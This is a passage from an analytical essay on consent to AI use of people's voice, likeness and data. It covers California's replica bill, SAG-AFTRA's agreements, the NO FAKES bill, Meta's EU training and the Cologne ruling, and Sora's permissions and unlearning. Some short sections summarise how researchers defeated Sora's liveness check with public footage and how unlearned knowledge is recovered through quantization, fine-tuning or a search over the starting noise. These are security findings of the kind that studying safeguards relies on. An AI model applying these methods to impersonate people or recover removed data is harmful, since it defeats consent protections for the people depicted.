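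An earlier draft of the California bill would also have covered clauses that let a company use a person's voice and likeness to train a generative AI system. It would have required the clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses", and would have deemed offending clauses unconscionable. *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), the version that passed in August, contains none of this. A studio can therefore acquire vaguely defined rights to train AI on an actor's performances without breaching section 927, provided that it does not replace her with a replica.

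The focus on work makes sense because the bill grew out of a labour dispute. But unlike a narrator, who at least knows she is selling her voice, Ruth had no idea her likeness was for sale.

### Union consent rules since 2023

Digital replicas were a major issue in the 2023 actors' strike. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, studios proposed obtaining actors' consent to replicas at "initial employment", and the union SAG-AFTRA feared that studios could then reuse actors' likenesses in other contexts without paying them again. The union later sponsored the California bill. The Recording Industry Association of America supported it, and the committee received no timely opposition, perhaps partly because the big studios had already accepted stricter rules.

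SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), which ran from November 9, 2023 to June 30, 2026, set rules for digital replicas of actors. The union explained them to its members in *A.I. Consent* (2024). A producer needed an actor's consent to create a replica with her participation and, with limited exceptions, needed it again for each use. Each time, the producer had to give her a reasonably specific description, and she had to sign or initial her consent separately. To get consent for a television series in advance, the producer had to identify each episode and describe what the replica would do in it. Any change required new consent.

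Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* criticised the phrase "reasonably specific description" as vague. In response to similar worries, the union said an arbitrator would interpret the phrase to mean a specific description. Asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who declined to be scanned, the union answered, "The short answer is yes." It said the gain was that actors would learn about the scan before taking the job instead of on set.

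The union and the studios announced a successor agreement on May 2, 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Screen Daily reported that members ratified it with 91.4% in favour. It runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several changes to the consent rules:

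| Issue | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from film footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as replicas made from a scan |
| Altering a scene without new consent | Allowed if the result stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | The script must be one the actor had received by her last day performing the scene |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 1, 2027 |
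| Use during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The change about scripts closed a gap similar to one that the states' exception for consistent uses might create. Before the change, a producer could have rewritten a scene after filming and argued that the altered version was "scripted". Without the strike rule, a producer could use an actor's replica during a strike that she had joined.

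Under the new agreement, a producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how it is used, unless the union approves the new owner and the owner accepts the same duties in writing. Producers must also have a business reason for requesting a scan, but they do not have to tell the actor what it is unless the actor asks.

The agreement gives actors much less control over training. A producer that is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial, public-facing generative AI system must notify the union and, on request, meet with it to discuss the licence. The actors cannot veto the deal, and this duty does not apply to a studio that trains its own model.

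### Whether a description or a lawyer is enough

A specific description is easy for a company to write. With one, the performer knows what she is selling, and a court can compare the description with what the company later did. Under these laws, a company that hires an unrepresented actor has a reason to write the limits down without waiting for her to ask.

Neither New York nor California defines "reasonably specific" or limits how long a licence can last. A contract that describes the intended use as "television commercials for household products, in any language, for 50 years" would probably be specific enough.

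A good lawyer would ask for a shorter term, a veto over political uses or a share of the income. She might also help a client who wants to sell broad rights, such as a retired actor with an attractive offer, get a fair price. This help is the best argument for letting a vague clause stand when the performer had a lawyer.

Many performers cannot afford a lawyer. Sage earned $400 for her recordings, and two hours of negotiation by a lawyer would cost $600 if the rate were $300 an hour. Neither law requires the company to pay this fee. The option therefore mainly helps people with valuable contracts, and performers doing small jobs depend on the description alone.

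Even a performer with a lawyer may have little choice. The lawyer can tell a narrator that a clause is terrible, but cannot make the publisher remove it if other narrators will accept it. Legal advice therefore does more to help performers understand a contract than to make their consent voluntary. A union can do more because it can threaten to strike, as SAG-AFTRA did in 2023. Freelancers on sites like Fiverr usually bargain alone and are most likely to need the states' protection.

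Requiring both a description and a lawyer for every replica would make many small jobs uneconomic. A better rule would require a specific, conspicuous description in every contract, and a lawyer or union only for long or very broad licences. The publisher could then clone Ruth's voice for two gardening books without paying for a lawyer, but it could not justify a clause allowing "any purpose" just because a lawyer was involved.

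### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would come closer to that arrangement by giving everyone a federal right to authorise replicas of their voice and likeness. Senators introduced this version on May 20, and the Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The committee reported an amended text on June 24. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

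Under the amended bill, a licence from a living adult would need a written agreement, the adult's signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. It could last no more than ten years. The original bill would have let an authorised representative sign instead, but the committee removed this option. A licence from someone under 18 could last no more than five years, would end when they turned 18 and would need a court's approval. These rules would not apply to licences under a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas. Unlike in New York and California, a private lawyer's involvement would not excuse a vague description.

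The ten-year limit would not stop a company from using replica recordings it had made before the licence ended, as long as it followed the licence's terms. A publisher could spend the tenth year generating a large stock of audiobooks in Ruth's voice, then sell them for decades. The rules would also apply only to licences signed after the bill became law.

Unlike the state laws, the bill is not limited to contracts for services, so it would cover a replica licence in a photo service's terms. "Improve the service" would almost certainly not count as a description of Ruth's shampoo advertisement. A clause that precisely described such advertisements might be valid even in small print, because the bill does not require licence terms to be conspicuous. The bill expressly accepts electronic signatures on requests to remove unauthorised replicas but does not define what counts as signing a licence,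 so the company could argue that Ruth signed when she pressed "Join".

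## Meta's AI training on public posts in Europe

On May 27, 2025, Meta began training its AI models on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram in the European Union. It told them about the plan and gave them a form for objecting, but did not ask for their consent. Meta relied on legitimate interests, a ground in European data protection law that allows some uses of personal data without consent after a balancing test. The dispute over the plan was therefore about whether Meta needed consent at all, while the replica laws in New York and California depend on what a person agreed to.

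### What Meta used and how people could object

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2024. Meta paused the plan in June after the commission raised concerns, and tried again the following April. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta said it would train on public posts and comments, and on people's questions to its Meta AI assistant, so that its models would learn European dialects, humour and local knowledge. It would notify users in the apps and by email, with a link to the objection form.

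The public material included photos, videos and captions from a profile's whole history, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection regulator, HmbBfDI. Users could object without giving a reason, but an objection applied only to future training because Meta could not remove what its models had already learned.

| Material | Did Meta plan to use it? | Who could prevent this |
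|---|---|---|
| An adult's own public posts and photos | Yes | That person, by objecting or making them private |
| Photos of someone on another adult's public account | Yes | The account holder |
| Photos on the public page of a school or company | Yes | The institution, by hiding or deleting them |
| Public posts from the account of someone under 18 | No | – |
| Private messages | Only if someone in the chat shared them with Meta's AI | Whoever was thinking of sharing them |

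The last row means that one member of a family chat can make everyone's messages available for training. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI features in encrypted messaging stay off until people opt in, and lists group consent among the problems providers have to consider.

In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) complains that in 2024 Meta hid its objection form so well that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. But she concedes that Meta gave its users more say than its rivals gave theirs. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training Grok on their tweets.

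### Why a clause in the terms is not consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Ruth pressed "Join", but that unambiguously showed only that she wanted an account, not that she agreed to a clause she never opened. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person noticed it.

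The other conditions are just as hard for general terms to meet. Consent is specific only if it relates to a particular purpose. If a company asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must write the request in plain language and set it apart from the rest. Ruth's company named no particular purpose and used a single button for everything.

Consent is freely given only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. A company will struggle to show that consent was freely given if it makes people accept a use of their data that the service doesn't need. Meta had already faced this problem when it offered Europeans a choice between paying for its services and consenting to personalised advertisements. Fortune (2024) reported that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, thought large platforms could not usually get valid consent by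 offering only those two options. Its chair said that most users consent to use the service and "do not understand the full implications of their choices".

To rely on consent for training, Meta would have had to ask for it separately, let users decline without losing their accounts, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

### Purpose, necessity and balancing

The GDPR does not rank consent above the other grounds for using personal data. A company may instead rely on legitimate interests if it passes three tests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies these tests to AI models. The Irish regulator requested the opinion after Meta paused its plan to train AI on public posts in Europe.

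The company must first have a lawful purpose that is real rather than speculative, and state it clearly and precisely. The opinion gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, which is close to what Meta said it was doing. But Meta was also training Llama, a general-purpose model that other people can build on. For such a model, regulators should expect the company to explain what the model will be able to do and whether others will receive it.

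Next, the use of personal data must be necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve it as effectively. Meta would fail this test if it could build an equally good assistant without personal data, or if it used far more of it than necessary. Meta argued that a model cannot learn how people in Cologne joke with one another without material that people there wrote.

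Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data the company uses must not outweigh the company's own interest. According to the EDPB, those people's interests include control over their own data, privacy and protection from fraud. Regulators should consider how sensitive the data is, how much the company takes, what the model might do with it, and whether people could reasonably expect this use when they posted. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation.

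Safeguards can determine whether a company's legitimate interests outweigh the interests of the people whose data it uses. Normally, people who object to a use based on legitimate interests must give grounds specific to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. As a safeguard, the opinion suggests letting people opt out unconditionally before training starts, which is roughly what Meta did.

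The opinion sets out criteria and leaves individual cases to regulators, so Meta overstated it in saying that it had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". Meta also changed that approach afterwards. On May 21, the Irish commission listed improvements Meta had made in response to its recommendations, including a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on training data and model outputs (DPC, 2025).

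### The Cologne decision

The consumer protection agency of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order against the training. The court heard the case on May 22 and refused the order the next day. Because the case was urgent, the judges made only a summary assessment of what was more likely than not. heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the judgment is final but the parties can still contest the issue in full proceedings.

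The court held that a commercial interest can be legitimate and accepted Meta's, which was to offer an assistant adapted to regional habits that could answer questions, plan holidays and create text, images and audio. It also accepted that the training was necessary. The agency had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with Meta's AI, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative.

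The harder question was whether people's interest in protecting their data outweighed Meta's interest in using it. In Meta's favour, anyone could already see the posts and find them with a search engine, so training was unlikely to expose people to new social or professional consequences. Meta also removed some identifying details, and a fact that appears only once in a huge dataset probably won't reappear in a model's answers. Against this, the court recognised that models sometimes memorise personal data, that nobody can fully explain how they work, and that data can be deleted later only to a limited extent.

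The court divided posts by date when considering whether users could have expected Meta to train AI on them. Meta had announced in June 2024 that it would start training on June 26, so the court found that people who posted after that day should have expected this, but people who posted earlier could not have been expected to. The judges said that training an AI model went far beyond the general product improvement that users might have expected. They still allowed Meta to use the older posts, because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and because the EU wants to be a world leader in trustworthy AI.

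This is the least convincing part of the ruling. If someone could not have foreseen the training when she posted, her only protection is the objection form, which helps only if she hears about it. The court thought Meta's notices were clear enough for the average user, but it did not know how many people had read them.

People who appeared in other people's photographs had even less protection. The judges admitted that these people could not prevent the training themselves, and that the pictures would include children whose parents or schools had posted them. They allowed the training because they thought the intrusion was fairly slight. The GDPR also bans most processing of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless the person has obviously made it public. The court held that when somebody else posted the data, the ban applies only once the person it describes asks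 Meta to remove it. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges were not entirely sure about this. They had reason for doubt, because someone who does not know that a relative has posted about their illness will not ask for the post to be removed.

The judges considered only the training. They set aside disinformation and other harm the finished models might cause, reasoning that it was not yet foreseeable and that people could sue over it separately. The EDPB takes a wider view and includes a model's potential uses and any controls against deepfakes in the balancing. For likeness, the wider view seems better, because the use of a person's photograph matters much more to them in a model that can draw recognisable people than in one that only answers questions about train times.

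Even under the court's approach, Ruth's photo service would probably lose, because it never told her about the training or gave her a chance to object, and its stated purpose was too vague. A ruling that it could train on her pictures also would not have allowed it to sell new ones to a shampoo company.

### Objections to the ruling and the opt-out

Pesch argues that the court relied too heavily on informal statements from a Meta product director and on the Irish regulator's statement, which appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. She also reports, based on accounts from two people who attended, one of them from the agency's side, that the judges had taken the opposite view at the hearing. Hamburg's regulator announced there that he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany, but he dropped the idea after the ruling.

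She is right that the Irish DPC's statement did not amount to approval. The DPC had not banned the training, but it said it would keep monitoring it and required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. In August a second German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because the matter was no longer urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

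The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objects to the opt-out itself. Brussels Signal (2025) reported noyb's argument that Meta put the burden on users and then let them exercise their right to object only before training began. *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (Foo, 2025) reports that noyb proposed that Meta ask people to opt in, or use anonymised data. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), wrote to Meta that the company had not justified its claims that the training was necessary and that its interest outweighed users' rights.

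noyb also commissioned a survey from the Gallup Institute of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. As noyb (2025) reports, 27% had not heard of the plan, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta telling them.

noyb was considering a class action at the time, so it had an interest in the result. Some people who saw the notices had probably forgotten them, and the 93% who did not say they wanted the training may include many who don't mind it. noyb's estimate that 68.5 million Europeans never heard of the plan also assumes that the rest of Europe resembles Germany, where the court cases made news. Even so, the survey undermines the court's reasoning about older posts, which depended on people knowing that they could object.

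noyb's report does not say how many people objected. A low figure would not show that the rest agreed, for the same reasons that an unchanged chatbot setting does not.

### The proposal to write the rule into law

The European Commission wants to settle the argument by amending the GDPR. Its proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package meant to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Their text would state expressly that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests (KIberblick, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Before the amendment can become law, the European Parliament must adopt its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, and then negotiate with the member states. In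 October 2026, Parliament's political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

Campaigners call the change a blanket permission. Schrems told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". The wording is narrower, because it refers to the existing legal ground, which includes the balancing test. The Commission's draft also gave people an unconditional right to object, so every developer would have to provide the safeguard that Meta offers voluntarily. But the change would make it much harder to argue that companies must ask first, and companies would still do the balancing themselves until a regulator or court intervened.

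### Murky consent or control

Defenders of legitimate interests can compare training on public posts to photographing a crowded square, where a tourist doesn't need everyone's permission. The comparison works fairly well for a public comment about a football match, but less well for 15 years of someone's photographs, which reveal far more about that person than the tourist's photo would.

The law professor Daniel Solove gives a different reason not to rely on consent. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. American law infers it from silence, and although European law requires a clear yes, people give it under pressure, hundreds of times, to uses that even experts cannot predict. Solove would keep consent but treat it as murky, somewhere between real permission and none, so that it gives a company only a weak and restricted licence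 to use the data. The company would then owe the person duties to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting her reasonable expectations, be loyal to her, and avoid unreasonable risk.

The experiments on reading support Solove's diagnosis. If Meta had shown everyone an opt-in screen, many would have pressed yes without understanding it, like the parents who failed the quiz about the children's app and consented anyway. Solove's duties would protect those people too. They would also be stricter about older posts than the Cologne court, which let Meta train on them even though it found that people could not have expected this. A duty not to thwart expectations should have led Meta to leave those posts out or ask people about them.

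Critics can reply that duties protect a person's interests as someone else judges them. Ruth may want no part in Meta's training because she dislikes the company, or because her sister is an illustrator who is losing work to image generators. A court would give these reasons little weight, since the training barely harms her. A consent requirement lets her refuse without persuading anyone. An unconditional opt-out preserves most of that power for people who know about it, which is why the survey's figures on awareness matter.

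Meta could also have asked for consent without much difficulty, since it already planned to notify its users and could have included yes and no buttons in the notice. The main drawback for Meta would have been losing the data of users who refused. If 7% of the 274 million European users in noyb's estimate had said yes, Meta would have had about 19 million volunteers. That might have been enough to teach a model regional humour, though the volunteers would not have been representative, since 10% of men but only 4% of women in the survey wanted to take part. noyb published these figures in August, too late for the Cologne court to consider them, but they are directly relevant to whether training without consent was necessary.

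An easy opt-out and enforceable duties seem sufficient for ordinary public text that people posted after a clear notice. Meta should have asked permission to use older posts, and to use faces and voices in models that can reproduce them. But an opt-in would still leave out people who appear in someone else's posts, such as a child on a school's page or a man in his cousin's photograph, because Meta would ask only the account holder. Only a duty on Meta, such as removing or blurring the faces of people it has not asked, would protect them.

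## Sora's likeness permissions and the withdrawal of consent

Meta let Europeans object only to future training because it could not remove what its models had already learned. OpenAI promised people more when it released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, on September 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the goal was to give users "end-to-end" control of their likeness, and they could revoke access to it at any time. Although the app closed less than seven months later, it is still a useful case because OpenAI asked for permission to use people's likeness separately from its general terms and gave them ways to withdraw it.

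### How the permissions worked

Sora users who wanted to let friends put them in videos first recorded their face and voice, using a feature that OpenAI called "cameos" and later renamed "characters". The app scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*). The recording gave Sora the material to depict the user and served as evidence that the user had agreed.

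Ruth would then have chosen who could use her likeness. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings: only her, people she approved, mutual followers, or everyone. She could see and delete any video that included her, even a draft on someone else's account. Nobody could download drafts that showed her, and published videos carried a watermark. Meta offers four similar settings for its video app, Vibes, and notifies people when someone uses their likeness, according to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*.

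At first, users had almost no control over how the people they admitted used their likeness, 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI then let users write instructions, such as a ban on political or violent content. It also added a strict mode, which limited embarrassing scenarios and major changes to a person's appearance when someone they did not follow used their likeness. These limits mattered most to people who let "everyone" use their likeness. The journalist Katie Notopoulos did so and found that a stranger had made a fetish video of her. The video looked harmless enough that Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubted any automatic filter could catch such material.

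Even so, this was a much better request for consent than the photo service's "Join" button. Ruth would have known that the app was going to generate videos of her, and she could have used it without recording herself.

### Where the controls failed

During Sora's invitation-only launch, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that he told his union about the videos. In a joint statement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) on October 20, OpenAI said that it had always required people to opt in and that it regretted these "unintentional generations". MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reported that OpenAI strengthened its filters and agreed to respond quickly to complaints.

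Cranston's case shows that an opt-in system also depends on a filter, because the settings protect only people who have recorded themselves. Everyone else relies on the filter to recognise and block their likeness. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, the filters caught 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used a person's likeness. It gives no figure for how often they blocked ordinary videos of people who had not agreed, the kind Cranston complained about.

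Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, attacked Sora's identity check. Its researchers used public footage of executives and entertainers to impersonate them, and got past the safeguards within 24 hours. Ostrovsky reports that they succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI responded that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system", while Reality Defender's chief executive said that any smart 10th grader could work out the tools. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making it sound easy. A successful attack does more damage than a filter that misses one video, because it creates a false record of consent and presumably gives the impostor the controls that should belong to the person depicted.

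At launch, OpenAI limited uploads of photographs showing realistic people, but it later loosened this restriction. By March 23, 2026, users could turn pictures of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people in them had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to characters. Still, the person in the photograph had recorded nothing and might never have heard of Sora, so OpenAI, like Photobucket, was relying on the user's word that this person had consented.

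### Children and the dead

Children and dead people cannot give valid consent, so somebody else has to decide for them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's or guardian's permission for users under 18. Sora also placed extra limits on how others could use teenagers' likenesses. Its photograph feature accepted pictures of younger children, with tighter moderation, but any relative or family friend could upload them and vouch for the children's consent.

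A parent can reasonably permit a silly birthday video that the family can delete. A parent's permission is harder to justify for something the child cannot undo as an adult, because it takes away a choice the child would soon have been able to make. The NO FAKES bill reflects a similar view, since it would end a minor's replica licence at 18.

Dead people got less protection than living ones, because a living person had to opt in, while someone had to opt out on a dead person's behalf. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025, after users made videos of him that his daughter Bernice King called "foolishness". The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin also complained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI cited free speech interests in depicting historical figures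 but let their representatives ask it to stop.

Bernice King pointed out that many states let estates control a dead person's likeness, for up to 100 years. These rights determine who can license the likeness, but an heir's signature does not show what the dead person would have accepted. The person's own instructions are better evidence and should take priority over what heirs want. Robin Williams, for example, left a trust restricting the use of his image for 25 years after his death, The Hollywood Reporter reported in 2015. Where there are no instructions, close family are the best available judges of a realistic imitation, though they should not be able to veto biography or satire. An opt-out also does nothing for a dead person who has no estate or prominent relative to request it.

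### The terms behind the controls

The licence behind these settings was broader than the settings. The November 13, 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* still contains a clause on Sora cameos. Anyone who uploads a cameo lets OpenAI copy, alter, share and show it in order to run and advertise its products. The uploader also gives other users a limited right to reproduce and remix it, but only within OpenAI's services.

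Under the clause, uploading a cameo counts as sharing a video publicly, with no exception for someone who chose "only me". The clause has no end date and does not mention revocation. Read alone, it would let OpenAI use Ruth's recording to advertise its products after she had barred everyone else from using her likeness.

A court might well read it more narrowly. In the Lovo case, Judge Oetken thought that what the buyer told the actors plausibly overrode the marketplace's general terms, and Ruth's choice of audience is similarly specific. OpenAI could point to the provision in its *Terms of Use* that makes them the entire agreement, replacing any earlier or simultaneous one. That might keep the promise of "end-to-end" control out of the contract, although a setting Ruth chose later would be harder to exclude. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability, where the law allows, to the greater of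 $100 and what she paid in the previous year.

Permission to train on users' content was separate from permission to use their likeness. Sora could use people's content for training unless they opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Turning off training in ChatGPT did not turn it off in Sora, which had its own setting, but a request through OpenAI's privacy portal covered both. A user who had restricted her likeness to herself and turned off training in ChatGPT could therefore still have been supplying training data through Sora.

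OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, lists Sora characters among the content it collects. OpenAI says it removes data within 30 days after a user deletes it, with some exceptions. One exception covers data that OpenAI had already de-identified and separated from the account while the user allowed training. This makes sense for a typed question about tax, but it is much less reassuring for a recording of someone's face and voice, which can identify them without an account name.

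### Four layers of withdrawal

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. AP (2026) mentioned earlier complaints about deepfakes but did not say they caused the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) stressed how much computing power Sora used. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also cited growing demand for computing and said that the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. None of these sources supports the idea that OpenAI closed the app because of disputes over consent.

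OpenAI shut down the app on April 26 and scheduled outside developers' access to end on September 24. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI says it will permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period. The notice does not mention models that OpenAI may have trained on that data, so closing the service may not have undone everything users had permitted.

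If Ruth had changed her mind while Sora was running, she would have had four different things to withdraw.

| What Ruth wants to undo | What she could do | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Future videos of her | Revoke access to her likeness | Videos made from other people's photographs of her |
| Videos already on Sora | Delete them, including other people's drafts | Copies saved before she deleted them |
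| Copies elsewhere | Ask each website or person to remove them | Any copy she cannot find or get removed |
| Her data's influence on trained models | Opt out of further training | What the models have already learned |

How easily a company can stop future videos depends on where the model gets the likeness. If the app supplies Ruth's recording each time a friend requests a video of her, the company can stop supplying the recording. Cranston's case was harder because he had given Sora no recording. The model had presumably learned what he looked like from its training data, so OpenAI had to rely on filters.

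OpenAI has little control over a video once it leaves the platform. The company said it could trace videos back to Sora with internal search tools, which could help Ruth prove that one is fake. But NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* found that free online tools can remove the watermark, so viewers may not realise they should ask whether a video is real.

### Why retraining removes the influence of data

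A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output. Training usually starts with random values. The developer gives the model some examples, measures its error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this with more examples, so each adjustment builds on the earlier ones.

A toy model with one parameter shows why a developer cannot simply subtract Ruth's contribution afterwards. The parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example in turn. Ruth's example is 8, and the next person's is 4.

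| Training data | Start | After Ruth's example | After the next example |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Ruth | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Without Ruth | 0 | – | 2 |

Ruth's example raised the parameter by 4. Subtracting 4 from the final value gives 0, but a model trained without her example would have ended at 2, because her example changed how far the next one moved the parameter. In a large model, the same thing happens to billions of parameters over a huge number of steps.

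Retraining solves this by starting again from parameter values that Ruth's data did not affect and leaving that data out, so that no training step depends on it. The developer also has to find and exclude duplicates of her recordings and any training material that an earlier model generated from them, or some of their influence will return.

Retraining a large model every time someone withdraws would be prohibitively expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing the training data into separate portions, training one model on each, and combining their answers. If Ruth's data is in only one of 20 equal portions, the developer can retrain that portion's model and keep the other 19. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and each model learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate.

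Even perfect retraining may not give Ruth what she wants. The new model could learn her face from pictures her friends posted, or a user could upload a photograph of her and ask the model to animate it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that removing data from a model's training is different from preventing the model from producing similar output.

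### How reliable approximate unlearning is

Approximate machine unlearning is an attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. One common method trains the model to do worse on the examples it should forget, while continuing to train it on other data to keep it useful. For image generators, developers often target a name or concept, so that a request for a particular person produces an image of somebody else. Approximate unlearning takes far less computation than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether the information is gone from the model or just doesn't appear in response to ordinary requests.

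Tests published in 2025 give good reason to suspect the latter. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took language models that had undergone unlearning and stored their parameters less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before this compression and 83% after it. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them reversed much of the change.

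Further training can also bring the information back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues took a language model that had undergone unlearning and trained it on general encyclopaedia material about Harry Potter. The model again produced passages from the books word for word.

The results for image generators are closer to Ruth's problem. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, examined models from which developers had supposedly erased particular concepts. These models build a picture out of random noise, and the researchers searched for and found starting noise that produced high-quality pictures of the erased concepts.

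Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues used a different test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained models on data that included deliberately corrupted examples, then tried to remove the effects of those examples. They used corrupted examples because their effects are easier to measure than those of ordinary data. Several practical unlearning methods failed, even with a fairly large computing budget.

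None of these experiments involved Sora, and results for language models may not carry over to video. Some of the attacks need direct access to the model's parameters, which an app's users do not have. A company that keeps its model private might therefore use unlearning to stop nearly everyone from generating Ruth's face. That would help her a good deal, but on this evidence the company should not tell her that it has removed her data.

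The problem of withdrawing consent is perhaps least serious at two extremes. If a company builds a voice model from Ruth's recordings alone, it can delete the whole model without affecting anyone else. One holiday photograph among billions is practically impossible to remove from a model without retraining, but it probably makes no difference to what anyone will see. The problem is more serious for people like Cranston, whom a general model can learn to depict from many sources.

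### Whether consent that cannot be fully withdrawn is valid

Consent to training can be valid even though nobody can fully take it back. A woman who publishes a memoir about her divorce can refuse to authorise a new edition, but she cannot make readers forget the old one. Her consent to publication was still valid. People also make permanent decisions when they donate kidneys or get tattoos, and many would resent being told that they are not free to do so.

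Withdrawing consent normally affects only what happens afterward, and it would be odd to hold an AI company to a stricter standard than a hospital. A participant who leaves a drug trial cannot undo the doses she has already taken, and under European data protection law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

But the memoirist has read the manuscript and knows that publication is permanent, and Ruth may lack both kinds of knowledge. Someone who records herself for an app with a delete button has reason to expect that she can undo her decision, especially if the company advertises "end-to-end" control. If Ruth agreed to training only because she thought she could undo it, and the company encouraged that belief, then her consent is probably invalid on Dougherty's account of disclosure. A company that said "we cannot remove what our models learn from this recording"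 would get fewer volunteers, but their consent would be sounder.

It is less clear whether a company that keeps using a trained model after Ruth withdraws consent is doing something new to her. If the model generates her face or voice, the company resembles a publisher that keeps printing a memoir after the author has withdrawn permission, because each new video is a fresh use of her identity. If the model learned from her recording how light falls on a cheek and now applies this to strangers, the company is more like a cook who keeps using a technique learned from a friend after they fall out.

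One workable rule is that a company should stop producing a recognisable Ruth when she withdraws consent, even if it has to change its filters, with a limited exception for a specific project that she agreed to see through. It may keep a general model that learned from her data, provided that she gave separate permission for training and knew it was permanent. Destroying a model that millions of people use would be a drastic way to remove an influence that nobody can detect.

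The rule offers no remedy to people who object to having contributed to the model at all. Ruth might not care whether the model can draw her, but hate having helped to build a product that is putting her sister, the illustrator, out of work. No filter can resolve that objection, so the company has to give her a real chance to refuse before it trains on her recording.

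## Personal agents that act in a user's name

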